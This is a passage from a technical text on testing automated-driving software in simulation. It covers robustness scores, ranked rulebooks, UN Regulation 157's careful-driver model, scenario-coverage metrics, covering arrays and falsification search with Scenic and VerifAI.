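*ρ* = the minimum over time of (*d* − 5).

If the distance is 12 metres at first, then 8 and then 4.2, the margins above the 5-metre minimum are 7, 3 and −0.8 metres. The smallest is −0.8, so the run failed by 80 centimetres. A requirement with "eventually", such as reaching the destination at some point, is scored by the maximum over time instead, because meeting it once is enough. When the tester joins two requirements with "and", the combined score is the smaller of their two scores.

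Taking the lowest margin as the score causes trouble when the requirements have different units. A run that misses its distance requirement by 0.8 metres and its time-to-collision requirement by 0.5 seconds scores −0.8, but only because 0.8 is the larger number. If the distance were in kilometres, the score would be −0.5, from the time requirement. Dividing each margin by a typical value first, for example 5 metres and 2 seconds, helps make them comparable.

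The minimum distance also doesn't reflect duration. A run that falls to 4.2 metres for a twentieth of a second scores the same as one that stays at that distance for half a minute. The accuracy of the minimum is also limited by how often the log records positions. When the cars are closing at 5.6 metres per second, the distance changes by 28 centimetres between steps of 0.05 seconds. If the log records only one position per second, the distance changes by 5.6 metres between entries, so the log can miss the violation.

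Robustness values make the remaining variation between repeats easier to interpret. Suppose that five repeats of one cut-in score 0.3, 0.5, −0.1, 0.4 and 0.2 metres. The verdict differs in the third run, but all five runs show a system with almost no margin. Scores of 6, 7, −4, 6 and 7 metres would mean that something different happened in the third run, and the tester should watch the recording.

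### Rules that conflict

If a distance requirement were the only one, an Ego that stayed parked would get an excellent score. Real driving involves several requirements, and sometimes no action satisfies them all. When a car cuts in very close, the Ego may have to choose between braking uncomfortably hard and swerving out of its lane. Many benchmarks score the result with a weighted sum of the measures, which means that enough comfort and speed can make up for a collision.

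A rulebook avoids this by ranking the rules. *ScenicRules*, the benchmark built on Scenic, scores each run against such a ranking by calculating an error value. Every broken rule adds 2 to the power of *m*, where *m* is the number of rules that rank below it. A small rulebook for the cut-in might look like this:

| Rule, highest priority first | Rules below it | Weight if broken |
|---|---|---|
| No collision | 3 | 8 |
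| Stay on the road | 2 | 4 |
| Keep 5 metres from the car ahead | 1 | 2 |
| No harsh braking | 0 | 1 |

An Ego that brakes hard and comes within 5 metres of the other car scores 3. One that avoids the other car by leaving the road scores 4, and one that collides but breaks no other rule scores 8. Each weight is larger than the sum of the lower weights, so obeying every minor rule cannot make up for breaking a major one. Rules of equal rank get equal weights.

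The error value depends only on which rules the Ego broke, so a scratch and a fatal crash count the same. *ScenicRules* therefore also calculates a violation score for each rule, with higher scores for worse violations. For collisions, the score is based on the kinetic energy lost in the impact. Kinetic energy grows with the square of speed, so a crash into a stationary car at 40 km/h involves four times as much energy as one at 20 km/h.

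The full benchmark has 19 rules, from avoiding pedestrians to limiting sideways acceleration. It sorts them into groups, such as safety-critical rules and passenger comfort, so that a user can reorder whole groups. For an ambulance on duty, a user might rank progress above staying on the correct side of the road.

### Do the rankings match human judgment?

*ScenicRules* checked its rankings against an existing data set of 92 traffic situations, in which people had compared pairs of ways to drive through the same situation. The rulebook's ranking matched the human choice in 80.9% of comparisons, close to the 82.3% for a conventional machine-learning model trained on the data. Individual people agreed with the overall human preference only about 84% of the time. The check left out progress and comfort because the data were unsuitable for them, so it provides no evidence about the lower end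 of the ranking.

Choosing a separate ranking for each situation raised the agreement to 86%, but the team scored those rankings on the same human answers it had used to choose them. The individual cases this revealed are more useful than the agreement figure. In one, several pedestrians walked close to the car. Under the standard rulebook, swerving to keep a distance ranked higher, but most people wanted the car to hold its course, apparently because the pedestrians had caused the problem.

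Small changes in the wording of a rule can also change the results. The standard version of one rule requires the whole car to be on the correct side of the road. When the team required only the car's centre to be there, the rulebook's preference changed in 69 comparisons and agreement fell from 81% to 79%. In another variant, the team used the direction the Ego was pointing, instead of its future path, to decide which vehicles were in front of it and which were beside it. Only 23 preferences changed and agreement rose slightly, but a different rule decided the outcome in 251 comparisons. A tester who wants to know why a system failed could therefore get a different answer from each version, even though overall agreement is almost the same.

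### Two drivers under the same rules

The team then tested two drivers in MetaDrive. One follows a planned path with a conventional feedback controller, and the other is a neural network trained by reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error with rewards. They drove in 200 common scenarios, selected to represent a much larger set, and 27 near-accidents based on Californian collision reports. The team ran each scenario with 30 sets of parameter values. The error value in the table is scaled so that breaking every rule gives 1.

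| Scenarios | Runs that broke a rule: conventional / learned | Mean error value: conventional / learned |
|---|---|---|
| Common, vehicles only | 77% / 97% | 0.13 / 0.13 |
| Common, with pedestrians or cyclists | 86% / 98% | 0.12 / 0.16 |
| Near-accident, vehicles only | 99% / 97% | 0.47 / 0.25 |
| Near-accident, with pedestrians or cyclists | 98% / 93% | 0.27 / 0.11 |

The high percentages are less alarming than they look, because breaking any one of the 19 rules is enough to count and a search program chose the parameter values partly to provoke violations. The error values are more informative. In common traffic, the learned driver broke rules more often, but in scenarios with only vehicles its mean error was about the same as the conventional driver's, so many of the extra violations were probably minor. In near-accidents, the conventional driver's error was about twice the learned driver's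 or more. A tester would therefore have picked the conventional driver from the common scenarios alone, but the learned driver if emergencies were the main concern.

The two drivers' scores apply to MetaDrive, where the learned driver had also trained. They don't show how either would do with CARLA's cameras, traffic and physics.

### Which crashes the Ego should have avoided

Some cut-ins are so close that no driver could prevent a crash. Counting them as failures would penalise the driving system for the tester's choice of parameters, but leaving out every difficult case would let it off too lightly. UN Regulation 157 draws the line by asking whether a competent and careful human driver could have avoided the collision. Its guidance describes this driver as a simple model, which works through a cut-in as follows:

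1. The driver notices the cut-in once the other car has moved 0.375 metres sideways from the centre of its lane.
2. Judging the risk takes another 0.4 seconds.
3. The brakes begin to act 0.75 seconds after that.
4. Braking builds up over 0.6 seconds to 0.774 g, or about 7.6 m/s².

In the cut-in from the beginning, the Ego drives at 100 km/h, and the other car drives at 80 km/h and moves sideways at 1 m/s. The model driver notices the cut-in after 0.375 seconds and starts to brake after 1.525 seconds. By then the gap has shrunk by 8.5 metres, and it shrinks by another 3.6 metres before the two speeds match. The driver therefore needs a gap of 12.1 metres. With the original gap of 20 metres, the driver has almost 8 metres to spare, so a driving system that crashes has failed. With a gap of 10 metres, the model driver crashes too, and the collision counts as unavoidable.

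The boundary depends heavily on the assumptions. A driver who reacts half a second later needs 14.8 metres, so a crash at 14 metres would no longer count against the system. The model also assumes a dry road and a driver who brakes without steering.

The result also depends on which speed the tester puts into the calculation. At 110 km/h, the model driver needs 19.7 metres instead of 12.1. If the tester uses the Ego's actual speed, software that drives too fast gets a better result, because crashes that were avoidable at a lower speed count as unavoidable. The tester can prevent this by using the speed a careful driver would have chosen. Unavoidable crashes are still worth scoring by impact speed, since a system that brakes early can make them much less severe.

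Regulation 157 covers only automated lane-keeping, mainly on motorways. It originally allowed speeds up to 60 km/h, and an amendment that took effect in January 2023 raised the limit to 130 km/h and permitted automatic lane changes. The European Union's Regulation 2022/1426 sets approval rules for fully automated vehicles, such as driverless shuttles, initially for small production runs. Manufacturers may use simulation as part of the evidence for approval if they show that it is credible.

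In January 2026, a UN working party approved draft rules for automated driving systems in general, and planned for the main vehicle-regulation forum to vote on them that June. The draft keeps the careful human driver as a benchmark but relies less on a fixed list of tests. Manufacturers would have to present a safety case, which is a structured argument backed by evidence, and keep monitoring their vehicles after release. For the cut-in scenario, they would have to justify their choice of parameters, driver model and simulator as well as report the results.

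## Measuring how much of the scenario space has been tested

Coverage is the share of a declared set of conditions that the tests have exercised. *Coverage Metrics for a Scenario Database* (De Gelder, Buermann and Op den Camp, 2024) takes two requirements for a coverage measure from earlier work on testing robots. The measure must be a percentage, and 100% must be achievable in practice. These requirements rule out kilometres driven, which have no upper limit, and the number of failures found, because nobody knows how many failures exist.

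The idea of measuring coverage comes from software testing, where engineers record, for example, which branches of a program their tests have run. Automated driving researchers adopted it slowly. Tahir and Alexander (2021), in *Coverage based testing for V&V and Safety Assurance of Self-driving Autonomous Vehicles*, searched the literature up to August 2019 and found only 26 works that used a coverage criterion for self-driving vehicles or similar systems. Many of these works didn't name the criterion they were using.

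### Buckets, crosses and targets

In OpenSCENARIO DSL, the tester declares the conditions with the `cover` directive. For the cut-in, the lines could look like this, if the program stores the Ego's speed, the side the other vehicle comes from and the kind of vehicle as fields:

```
event cut_in_start is @change_lane.start

cover(ego_speed, unit: kph, range: [10..130], every: 10,
    event: cut_in_start)
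cover(side, event: cut_in_start)
cover(vehicle_kind, event: cut_in_start)
cover(cut_in_cells, items: [ego_speed, side, vehicle_kind],
    event: cut_in_start, target: 50)
```

The `range` and `every` arguments divide the speeds from 10 to 130 km/h into 12 buckets. The last directive is a cross, which counts every combination of the listed items. With two sides and, for example, five kinds of vehicle, there are 12 × 2 × 5 = 120 combinations, or cells. The `target` argument sets how many times each cell has to occur. A target of 50 therefore requires at least 6,000 runs, and more if any run lands in a cell that has already reached its target.

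The `event` argument determines when the tool reads the values. According to ASAM's *Coverage*, the default is the end of the scenario. By then the Ego may have braked from 100 to 80 km/h, so the speed buckets would reflect its reaction instead of the situation it faced. A cross can combine only items that the tool reads at the same event.

Because the tool counts what happened in the runs, it can show when a scenario doesn't match the goals. The cut-in program in OpenSCENARIO DSL started the Ego at 36 to 72 km/h. Unless the Ego speeds up before the lane change, those runs can fill only five of the 12 speed buckets, and coverage stops at 42% no matter how long the tests continue.

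The tester can exclude values with `ignore`, which is reasonable for speeds outside the operational design domain. Ignoring values can also raise coverage without any new runs. If the tests have filled 96 of the 120 cells, coverage is 80%. If the 20 cells above 110 km/h are all empty, ignoring those speeds raises coverage to 96%, or 96 of the remaining 100 cells. A coverage figure is therefore hard to interpret without the list of ignored values. The related argument `illegal` marks values that indicate a malfunction of the Ego.

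Two tools may also calculate different percentages from the same runs, because the standard doesn't specify how to calculate the grade. Suppose every cell has occurred 49 times and the target is 50. A tool that counts only finished cells reports 0%, and one that gives partial credit reports 98%. Bucket sizes also affect the percentage. If the tester leaves out `range` and `every`, ASAM suggests five default buckets for a quantity such as speed, which would reduce the 120 cells to 50.

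### How many runs a cell needs

If each run falls into one of the 120 cells at random, with equal chances, the average number of runs needed to hit every cell once is

120 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/120) ≈ 644.

The first 120 runs reach about 76 cells. Progress then slows, and the last empty cell alone takes another 120 runs on average. Filling every cell takes many more runs when some cells are less likely to come up than others. If one of the five kinds of vehicle appears in only 2% of runs, filling its 24 cells takes about 4,500 runs. Constraining the later runs to the cells that are still empty is more efficient.

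One run per cell is enough for coverage but says little about how often the software fails there. Arab, Khaleghi and Aslansefat (2026), in *Risk Assessments for Evasive Emergency Maneuvers in Autonomous Vehicles*, give a formula for the number of independent runs *n* per cell:

*n* ≥ ln(2/*δ*) / (2*ε*²),

where *ε* is the permitted error in the measured success rate and *δ* is the chance of exceeding it. For an error of at most 10 percentage points with 95% confidence, each cell needs 185 runs. With 50 runs, the error can be as large as 19 points.

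The formula holds for each cell separately, not for all cells at once as Arab and colleagues say. At 95% confidence, about six of 120 cells could exceed the permitted error. Keeping all of them within 10 points means dividing *δ* by 120, which raises the requirement to 424 runs per cell, or about 51,000 in total.

Counting cells also assumes that each run represents its whole cell. Zhao, Yurtsever and colleagues (2022), in *Formal Certification Methods for Automated Vehicle Safety Assessment*, call the region a single run represents its "coverage volume", and admit it is optimistic to assume the field will agree on its size. A pass at 91 km/h does not guarantee a pass at 99 km/h, even though both speeds fall in the same 10 km/h bucket. Arab and colleagues therefore also require tests at the edges of the buckets. When they simulated a lorry blocking a T-junction, one of the emergency responses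 they studied applied in only 1.9% of the feasible parameter space, and coarse buckets could easily miss a region that small.

Zhao and colleagues propose dividing the number of tests verified as safe by the number required, which combines coverage and performance in one number. The result is 75% whether a tester runs 90 of the 120 required tests and all of them pass, or runs all 120 and 30 end in a crash. Reporting coverage and performance as separate percentages would distinguish these cases.

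### Full marks with most combinations untested

Adding three factors with four levels each, such as weather, light and road surface, increases the number of cells to 120 × 4 × 4 × 4 = 7,680. At five minutes a run, one run per cell takes almost 27 days on one machine, and 50 runs per cell take more than three and a half years.

The cheapest way out is to drop the cross and count each parameter separately. Chandra Shekar and Arab (2025), in *Safety-Centered Scenario Generation for Autonomous Vehicles*, do this with their Scenario Coverage Index. They tested CARLA's built-in driver in six types of scenario and defined five parameters: the car's speed, the speed of a pedestrian or cyclist, the angle of approach, the distance and the time of appearance. They divided these into 7, 5, 8, 9 and 6 values. The index is the average share of values that occurred, here with equal weights:

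(7/7 + 5/5 + 8/8 + 9/9 + 6/6) / 5 = 1.0.

Chandra Shekar and Arab describe this as 100% coverage of the parameter space, but the five parameters have 7 × 5 × 8 × 9 × 6 = 15,120 possible combinations of values. The team ran 1,024 simulations, so at least 93% of the combinations remained untested. The untested share is probably higher, because half of the simulations were of vehicle-to-vehicle scenarios, where the speed of a pedestrian or cyclist does not apply.

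Nine runs would have been enough for the same score. Each run only has to use a new distance, and the other parameters have fewer values, so the same nine runs can cover those too. These runs could pair high speeds only with long distances, in which case the car would never approach anyone fast from nearby.

The team also calculated that its tests covered 87% of the combinations it considered critical, such as a high speed with little time to react. This figure is more useful because it counts combinations, but it depends on which combinations the team chose as critical.

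### Covering pairs and triples

A covering array is a compromise between counting single values and testing every combination. It is a list of runs in which every pair of values (or every triple, in a larger array) occurs at least once. With three yes-or-no conditions, four runs can cover every pair:

| Run | Rain | Night | Lorry cuts in |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | no | no | no |
| 2 | no | yes | yes |
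| 3 | yes | no | yes |
| 4 | yes | yes | no |

Any two columns contain all four combinations of yes and no. The array leaves out four of the eight combinations of all three conditions, including a lorry that cuts in on a rainy night.

The two factors with the most levels set a lower limit on the number of runs needed to cover every pair. In the larger cut-in example, these are speed, with 12 levels, and the kind of vehicle, with five, so covering every pair takes at least 12 × 5 = 60 runs. Covering every triple takes at least 12 × 5 × 4 = 240 runs, because the factor with the next most levels has four. Arrays of exactly these sizes exist for the numbers of levels in this example.

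| Goal | Fewest runs | Share of the 7,680 cells |
|---|---|---|
| Every single value | 12 | 0.2% |
| Every pair | 60 | 0.8% |
| Every triple | 240 | 3.1% |
| Every cell | 7,680 | 100% |

The reduction in runs is large in other cases too. For the five parameters that Chandra Shekar and Arab used, a standard construction covers every pair of values in 81 runs and every triple in 729, so their 1,024 simulations would have been enough to test every triple.

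An array for pairs can miss a failure that needs three conditions. There are 240 combinations of speed, vehicle kind and weather, and 60 runs can cover at most a quarter of them. Similarly, the array for triples can miss a failure that needs four conditions. A combination may also occur in only one run, which can easily miss an intermittent failure.

One fault can also hide others. Suppose the driving software stops at the roadside whenever it rains heavily. Every run with heavy rain in the array still counts as a test of the pairs of conditions it contains, such as a lorry on a wet surface, although the software never dealt with the lorry. Working out which condition caused a failure requires a different test plan, called a factorial design.

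### Picking scenarios that are unlike one another

Arrays work well when every scenario has the same factors. They are less convenient for choosing among traffic situations in which the vehicles' positions and manoeuvres vary. *ScenicRules* used a program generator for Scenic that could combine positions and manoeuvres in more than a million ways with up to three other road users. It then used the k-center greedy selection algorithm to choose a benchmark from a smaller set.

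The team wrote each scenario as a short list of codes, one for what the Ego does and two for each other road user, giving its position relative to the Ego and its manoeuvre. The distance between two scenarios is the number of codes that differ. The order of the other road users doesn't matter, so the program tries every order and takes the smallest distance. The selection works like this:

1. Start with one scenario.
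2. For each scenario not yet selected, find the distance to the nearest selected one.
3. Select the scenario for which this distance is largest.
4. Repeat the last two steps until the set has the desired size.

With two other vehicles and a pedestrian, there were 3,232 feasible scenarios, each written as a list of seven codes. The team selected 100, and each of the remaining 3,132 differed from its nearest selected scenario in at most two codes. The selection also included every manoeuvre, every position, and every combination of position and manoeuvre for the other road users.

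Two changes can matter a great deal, though. Suppose a car cuts in from the faster lane while another car drives behind the Ego. If a selected scenario has the same cars but the one in the faster lane stays there, it differs by only one code, yet it doesn't test a cut-in. The distance counts all changes equally because it contains no information about danger. It also leaves out speeds and gaps, and the ranges for those in each selected program need their own tests.

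### Classifying recorded drives with trees

The methods so far start from a plan. Another approach lets simulated traffic run, or records real traffic, and then classifies what happened. *Tree-Based Scenario Classification* (Schallau, Naujokat and colleagues, 2023) derives the classes from a tree of features. Three independent yes-or-no features, such as oncoming traffic, a crossing pedestrian and a left turn, would give eight classes. The tree removes combinations that make no sense, for instance by allowing a lane change only on the branch for roads with several lanes.

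A logical formula determines whether each feature is present. Real recordings are messy, so many formulas only require a condition to hold most of the time. For example, the Ego counts as driving through a junction if it is on one in at least 80% of the recorded moments.

Schallau and colleagues recorded 100 CARLA simulations of five minutes each, with up to 200 vehicles and 30 pedestrians, and treated every vehicle in turn as the Ego. They divided the result, 1,104 hours of driving, into 113,767 segments. The more kinds of feature they combined, the lower the coverage:

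| Features | Share of classes that occurred |
|---|---|
| Road layout and signs | 100% |
| Weather, time of day and amount of traffic | 97% |
| Other road users | 72% |
| Road layout, signs and other road users | 48% |
| All features | 26% |

More of the same driving would probably have raised the lower figures only slowly. When road layout, signs and other road users were combined, 175 classes occurred, and 15 of them accounted for three quarters of the segments. Overtaking occurred in only 0.25% of segments on roads with several lanes.

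For the full tree, 3,702 classes were missing, too many to read through, so Schallau and colleagues also looked for pairs of features that never occurred together. They found only a few, including a stop sign in heavy traffic, which a tester could easily stage. The tree gives only an upper limit on the number of classes, so some of the missing ones may be impossible, which would make the 26% somewhat too low.

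The percentages also depend on which features the tree includes. For roads with several lanes, it has four features for how other road users relate to the Ego: oncoming traffic, a crossing pedestrian, following a vehicle and overtaking. Cut-ins aren't among them, so tests could cover 100% of this part of the tree without including a cut-in.

### Comparing simulated traffic with real traffic

Mühlenstädt and Bause represent traffic as a graph. Each road user is a node, and the links show who follows whom, who drives alongside and who comes from the opposite direction. During a cut-in, the link between the two cars changes from "neighbour" to "leading vehicle". The graph can include any number of road users, whereas a table of parameters needs a new column for each one.

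A program searched two sets of traffic scenes for 18 predefined common patterns, each with two to five road users. One set had 17,000 real scenes from Argoverse 2, a collection of recordings from six American cities. The other had 2,050 simulated scenes from CARLA with partly random traffic. The patterns covered 62% of the nodes, so more than a third of the road users did not fit any of them.

The comparison revealed gaps that a count of the simulated scenes alone would not have shown. A car moving out of the lane ahead at a junction appeared in 8.2% of the real scenes but only 0.3% of the simulated ones. Following and overtaking occurred together in 15.2% of the real scenes and 1.8% of the simulated ones. Even when a pattern was common in both sets, some speeds were rare in simulation. When the Ego had one vehicle ahead and another alongside, the one alongside rarely drove at 12 to 15 m/s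 in CARLA.

Comparing tests with real traffic is better than comparing them with a made-up list, but it can't reveal situations missing from both sets. Mühlenstädt and Bause also trained a neural network to convert each graph into a list of numbers, with similar scenes getting similar numbers. Testers can then find near-duplicates and unusual scenes without defining patterns first, but they can't easily tell what a difference between two lists means on the road.

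### Checking a database of scenarios

Test scenarios can also come from recorded traffic, and testers then need to check whether the scenario database is complete enough. De Gelder and colleagues ask separately whether the scenarios cover the operational design domain and whether they cover what is in the recordings.

For the domain, they sort scenarios into categories, such as cut-ins, and attach tags, such as "truck" or "vehicle alongside on the left". If *N* is the number of scenarios in a category with a given tag, and the tester wants at least *n* of each, then

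coverage = the average of min(*n*, *N*) / *n* over all combinations of tag and category.

They tried this on the drone recordings of German motorways, with 18 tags and ten categories. For *n* = 10, coverage was 100%. For *n* = 100, their counts give 96.6%, because nine of the 180 combinations had fewer than 100 scenarios. The rarest combination, in which the Ego changes lane in front of another vehicle while some vehicle nearby moves to the right, had only 12. The table of counts is more useful than the percentage, which is an average and doesn't show which combinations are rare. In the table, only 161 of the 2,992 cut-ins had a vehicle alongside the Ego on the left, where the Ego might otherwise have swerved.

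De Gelder and colleagues found that at least one scenario was taking place during about 75% of the recorded time. Adding a category for driving with no vehicle ahead would raise this to 100%, but that category would add little for a tester interested in conflicts. They warn that very general categories, or software that detects scenarios where there are none, can also produce a perfect score.

They also counted how many nearby vehicles played a main part in at least one scenario. Coverage was complete only for vehicles in the Ego's own lane and within 10 metres ahead. It fell sharply when they included neighbouring lanes and the road behind. This is a concern for cut-in tests, because a car close behind can make hard braking dangerous.

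### Covering the ways a rule can apply

*STADA* (Saha, Woodlief and colleagues, 2026) presents a test generator of the same name that starts from a traffic rule. Many rules have the form "if this situation arises, the car must do that". A run in which the situation never arises can't show whether the car obeys the rule, however many buckets it fills. STADA therefore looks for all the different ways the situation can arise.

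The rule for following a moving vehicle applies once three conditions all hold: the Ego is close to the vehicle, behind it and in the same lane. Just before that, at least one condition was false, which leaves 2³ − 1 = 7 possible combinations, of which four are physically possible. In one, only the distance changes, because the Ego has caught up with the vehicle. In another, only the lane changes, because the two were already close and one has moved into the other's lane, as in a cut-in.

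STADA turns each possibility into a graph of the required relations and uses Scenic to generate matching starting scenes. It then plans routes for all the vehicles, favouring routes that differ from one another. During the run, the other vehicles slow down when ahead of the Ego and speed up when behind it, which keeps them close enough for the rule to apply. Afterwards, a program checks whether the intended situation occurred.

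Saha and colleagues measure coverage by three criteria:

- **All configurations** is the share of the feasible possibilities that occurred.
- **Single flips** counts only cases in which exactly one condition changes. It resembles a criterion from conventional software testing that checks whether each condition can affect the outcome on its own. If several conditions always changed together, a fault linked to one of them could stay hidden.
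- **Any configuration** is the share of rules whose situation arose at all, in whatever way.

The team took eight rules from Virginia's traffic law, later adding a relaxed version of one, and tested two neural driving systems in CARLA, InterFuser and TransFuser++. For comparison, it also ran random traffic with the same number of vehicles as STADA used, random traffic with ten times as many, and programs from ScenicNL, the system by Elmaaroufi and colleagues that writes Scenic from descriptions. The busier random traffic was the best of these alternatives. The totals were the same for both driving systems:

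| Criterion | STADA | Random traffic, ten times as many vehicles |
|---|---|---|
| All configurations | 12 of 15 (80%) | 5 of 15 (33%) |
| Single flips | 11 of 13 (85%) | 5 of 13 (38%) |
| Any configuration | 7 of 9 (78%) | 4 of 9 (44%) |

STADA passed the busier traffic's final coverage within 10 to 12 of its 80 simulations. More vehicles don't always help, because a crowded road leaves little room to change lanes. ScenicNL covered only 6% or 13% by the first criterion, depending on the driving system. The comparison put ScenicNL at a disadvantage, because the team used a 2023 version of GPT-4 and requested each program only once. Only three of the eight programs compiled, and the missing runs counted as covering nothing.

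STADA missed three configurations, for different reasons. One rule required the Ego and another vehicle to arrive at a junction within the same twentieth of a second. After the team relaxed "in the next frame" to "eventually", STADA produced arrivals as little as 0.15 seconds apart for one driving system and 0.40 for the other. Both versions of the rule count towards the 15, so this miss reflects the rule's wording. Another missed configuration involved following an emergency vehicle, and more runs might have produced it.

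The last gap came from the tested systems. One rule applies when the Ego overtakes by using the opposite lane. STADA planned such routes, but neither system had learned to overtake this way, and both stayed behind the slower vehicle. STADA was the only method that got them past a bicycle.

It isn't obvious how to count a manoeuvre that the software never performs. Software that never overtakes can't break a rule about overtaking, for example, so a tester might leave that rule out of the coverage measurement. But the next version may overtake, and the same scenario files would then lead to untested situations. Testers therefore have to measure this kind of coverage again after every change to the software.

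All the simulations ran in one town at noon in clear weather, so the 80% covers only the ways the rules can apply under those conditions.

### Inputs and behaviour

In the cut-in, the tester chooses the inputs, which are the kind of vehicle, its side and the gap. The Ego's behaviour is how it brakes and steers. Runs can fill all 120 cells while the Ego only brakes gently, and the tester then learns nothing about its emergency braking or swerving.

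The `cover` directive can also count behaviour, for example by sorting runs into buckets by the Ego's hardest braking. The difficulty is deciding which buckets full coverage should include. An empty bucket for violent braking may mean that the tests were too easy, or that the software keeps enough distance to avoid braking that hard. In the second case, a target of 100% would reward worse driving. For behaviour, it seems more sensible to look at which buckets are filled and investigate why the others are empty.

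*ScenicRules* counts the different combinations of rules that each driver broke. In common scenarios without pedestrians or cyclists, the conventional driver broke 168 combinations and the learned driver broke 205. In the corresponding near-accidents, the conventional driver broke more, with 144 combinations to the learned driver's 100. These counts show how varied the failures were, which a crash percentage doesn't, but there is no sensible total to divide them by.

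More varied inputs don't necessarily produce more useful tests. In *Assessing Behaviour Coverage in a Multi-Agent System Simulation for Autonomous Vehicle Testing*, Franco-Vivo (2025) placed one to five simulated pedestrians beside a straight road. Some moved at random, some stepped out when the car came near, and some planned their movements. A test counted as interesting if a pedestrian got in the car's way while the car could still avoid a collision. When there were few pedestrians, the more capable ones produced more interesting tests but covered fewer situations.

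This is partly because each test stopped as soon as it became interesting, leaving less time for new situations to occur. Franco-Vivo also did not account for whether the car passed, so the experiment is evidence about how the two measures relate, not about finding faults.

### Does higher coverage find more faults?

There is little evidence that testing more of the scenario space finds more faults. Saha and colleagues report which situations arose, but not how often the driving systems broke a rule in them. The tree, graph and database studies don't count faults either.

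The comparison by Chandra Shekar and Arab comes closest. Handwritten scenarios scored 0.68 on their coverage index and included 8 unusual dangerous cases. Templates scored 0.82 and produced 12, and the language model scored 1.0 and produced 23. The three methods rank in the same order on both measures, but three is a small number, and they differ in much more than coverage. An unusual scenario also doesn't necessarily reveal a fault in the software.

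Larger sets of tests tend to have higher coverage and find more faults because they contain more runs. A fair experiment would plant faults in the driving software, run many sets of equal size but different coverage, and count the planted faults each set finds.

Suppose the software fails whenever a particular kind of vehicle cuts in at a particular range of speeds. One random run in 60 meets both conditions, so 60 random runs have a 36% chance of missing the fault. The 60-run covering array for pairs always finds it. If the fault also needs one of four types of weather, the array has about a 25% chance of finding it, compared with 22% for 60 random runs. The array's advantage over random runs therefore depends on how many conditions it takes to make the software fail, which testers usually don't know in advance.

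These coverage measures don't account for conditions that nobody declared, such as whether the other vehicle's indicator is on. If all 120 cells are full but the indicator was on in every run, adding its state (on or off) as a fourth item doubles the number of cells and cuts coverage to 50%.

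## Searching for failures and estimating how often they occur

Coverage methods spread runs over the scenario space. A tester who mainly wants to find failures can concentrate them instead, using the result of each run to choose the next. Engineers call this falsification because it looks for runs that violate a requirement. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes falsification from two related tasks: finding the most likely failure and estimating the probability that the system fails. Runs that suit one of these tasks can give a badly wrong result for another.

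### The loop between Scenic and VerifAI

VerifAI is a toolkit from the University of California, Berkeley, that Dreossi, Fremont and colleagues introduced in *VERIFAI* (2019). It joins a Scenic program, a simulator and a search method in a loop:

1. A sampler picks values for the parameters, and Scenic builds the rest of the scene around them.
2. The simulator runs the scenario with the system under test driving the Ego.
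3. A monitor scores the run, usually by its robustness value, which is negative if the run violated the requirement.
4. VerifAI stores the parameter values and the score in a table, and the sampler picks the next values.

The loop needs no access to the driving software's code or to any neural network inside it.

In the cut-in program, the tester replaces `Range` with `VerifaiRange` for every parameter that the search should control, and adds a line that records the distance between the cars:

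```
param verifaiSamplerType = 'ce'      # cross-entropy
v = VerifaiRange(10, 20)
gap = VerifaiRange(10, 50)
closing = VerifaiRange(2, 6)
record (distance from other to ego) as separation
```

Scenic gets these values from VerifAI first and then draws everything else, such as the weather, from the program's own distributions. The same speed and gap can therefore get a good score in one run and a bad one in the next because it rained. A short Python script supplies the monitor and starts the search:

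```
class KeepDistance(specification_monitor):
    def __init__(self):
        def specification(simulation):
            series = simulation.result.records['separation']
            return min(d for step, d in series) - 5
        super().__init__(specification)

falsifier = generic_falsifier(
    sampler=ScenicSampler.fromScenario('cut_in.scenic'),
    monitor=KeepDistance(),
    falsifier_params=DotMap(n_iters=1000, fal_thres=0,
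        save_error_table=True, save_good_samples=True),
    server_class=ScenicServer)
falsifier.run_falsifier()
```

An example in VerifAI's *Basic Usage* sets the violation threshold, `fal_thres`, to 0.5, which suits a monitor that returns true or false. If the monitor returned a score in metres, the same threshold would count a run with 0.3 metres to spare as a violation. The example also discards runs that satisfied the requirement, so a tester who copies it can't compare failures with successes.

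In one early test, Dreossi and colleagues had a simulated car steer around a broken-down vehicle and some traffic cones. The parameters chosen for the search were the positions of all the objects, the colour of the broken-down vehicle, and the Ego's speed and reaction time. Because these included colour, the search was able to find that the neural network missed the cones when the vehicle behind them was orange, which made the Ego change lanes too late and crash.

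### How the samplers choose the next run

VerifAI's *Search Techniques* divides the samplers into passive ones, which ignore the scores, and active ones, which use them.

**Random sampling** requires no assumptions about where the failures are. If one run in 1,000 fails, finding a failure takes 1,000 runs on average, and near misses don't affect which scenarios are run next. But it is the only one of these samplers whose share of failed runs directly estimates the probability of failure under the distribution that the tester sampled from.

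**Halton sampling**, Scenic's default for VerifAI parameters, follows a fixed sequence that fills a range evenly. For a gap between 10 and 50 metres, the standard sequence starts 30, 20, 40, 15, 35, 25, 45. This avoids the clumps and holes of random draws, so it suits a first look at two or three parameters. It works less well with many parameters because each one's sequence is built on a different prime number, and the sequences for larger primes rise almost together at first. The seventh and eighth parameters use 17 and 19, so both climb steadily from the bottom of their ranges to near the top in the first 16 runs, and a tester who stopped there couldn't tell their effects apart.

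**Cross-entropy sampling** divides each parameter's range into buckets and moves probability towards the buckets that produce failures. In a simple version, each failure multiplies all the bucket probabilities by 0.9, then adds 0.1 to the bucket that the failure came from. With five equal buckets, one failure at a short gap raises that bucket's probability from 20% to 28%, and ten in a row raise it to 72%.

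*Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (Fremont, Chiu and colleagues, 2020) applied this method to a Boeing prototype that uses a camera to steer an aircraft along a runway. At first, the sampler was equally likely to place the aircraft anywhere along the first 2,000 metres. After about 1,200 runs, it placed the aircraft between 1,200 and 1,600 metres in 95% of cases. Another runway crosses there and hides the markings.

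The method assumes that failures cluster in particular buckets of individual parameters. Suppose the software fails at short gaps on dry roads and at long gaps in rain. Short and long gaps then produce equally many failures, as do dry and wet roads, so nothing pushes the probabilities towards the dangerous combinations. The sampler also tends to return to the first weakness it finds and may never reach another. A tester with a good guess about where failures occur can speed up the search by starting from a non-uniform distribution, such as one that favours short gaps.

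**Bayesian optimisation** fits a statistical model to the scores so far. The model predicts a score for every untested point and how uncertain that prediction is, and the sampler picks a point where a very low score is plausible. This can save many runs when each simulation is slow and there are only a few parameters. The method assumes that similar scenarios get similar scores, but Corso and colleagues warn that robustness values don't always change smoothly. In the cut-in, for example, the smallest distance can jump from a near miss to tens of metres if the Ego slows down just enough that the other car never moves over. Differences between repeated CARLA runs also add noise.

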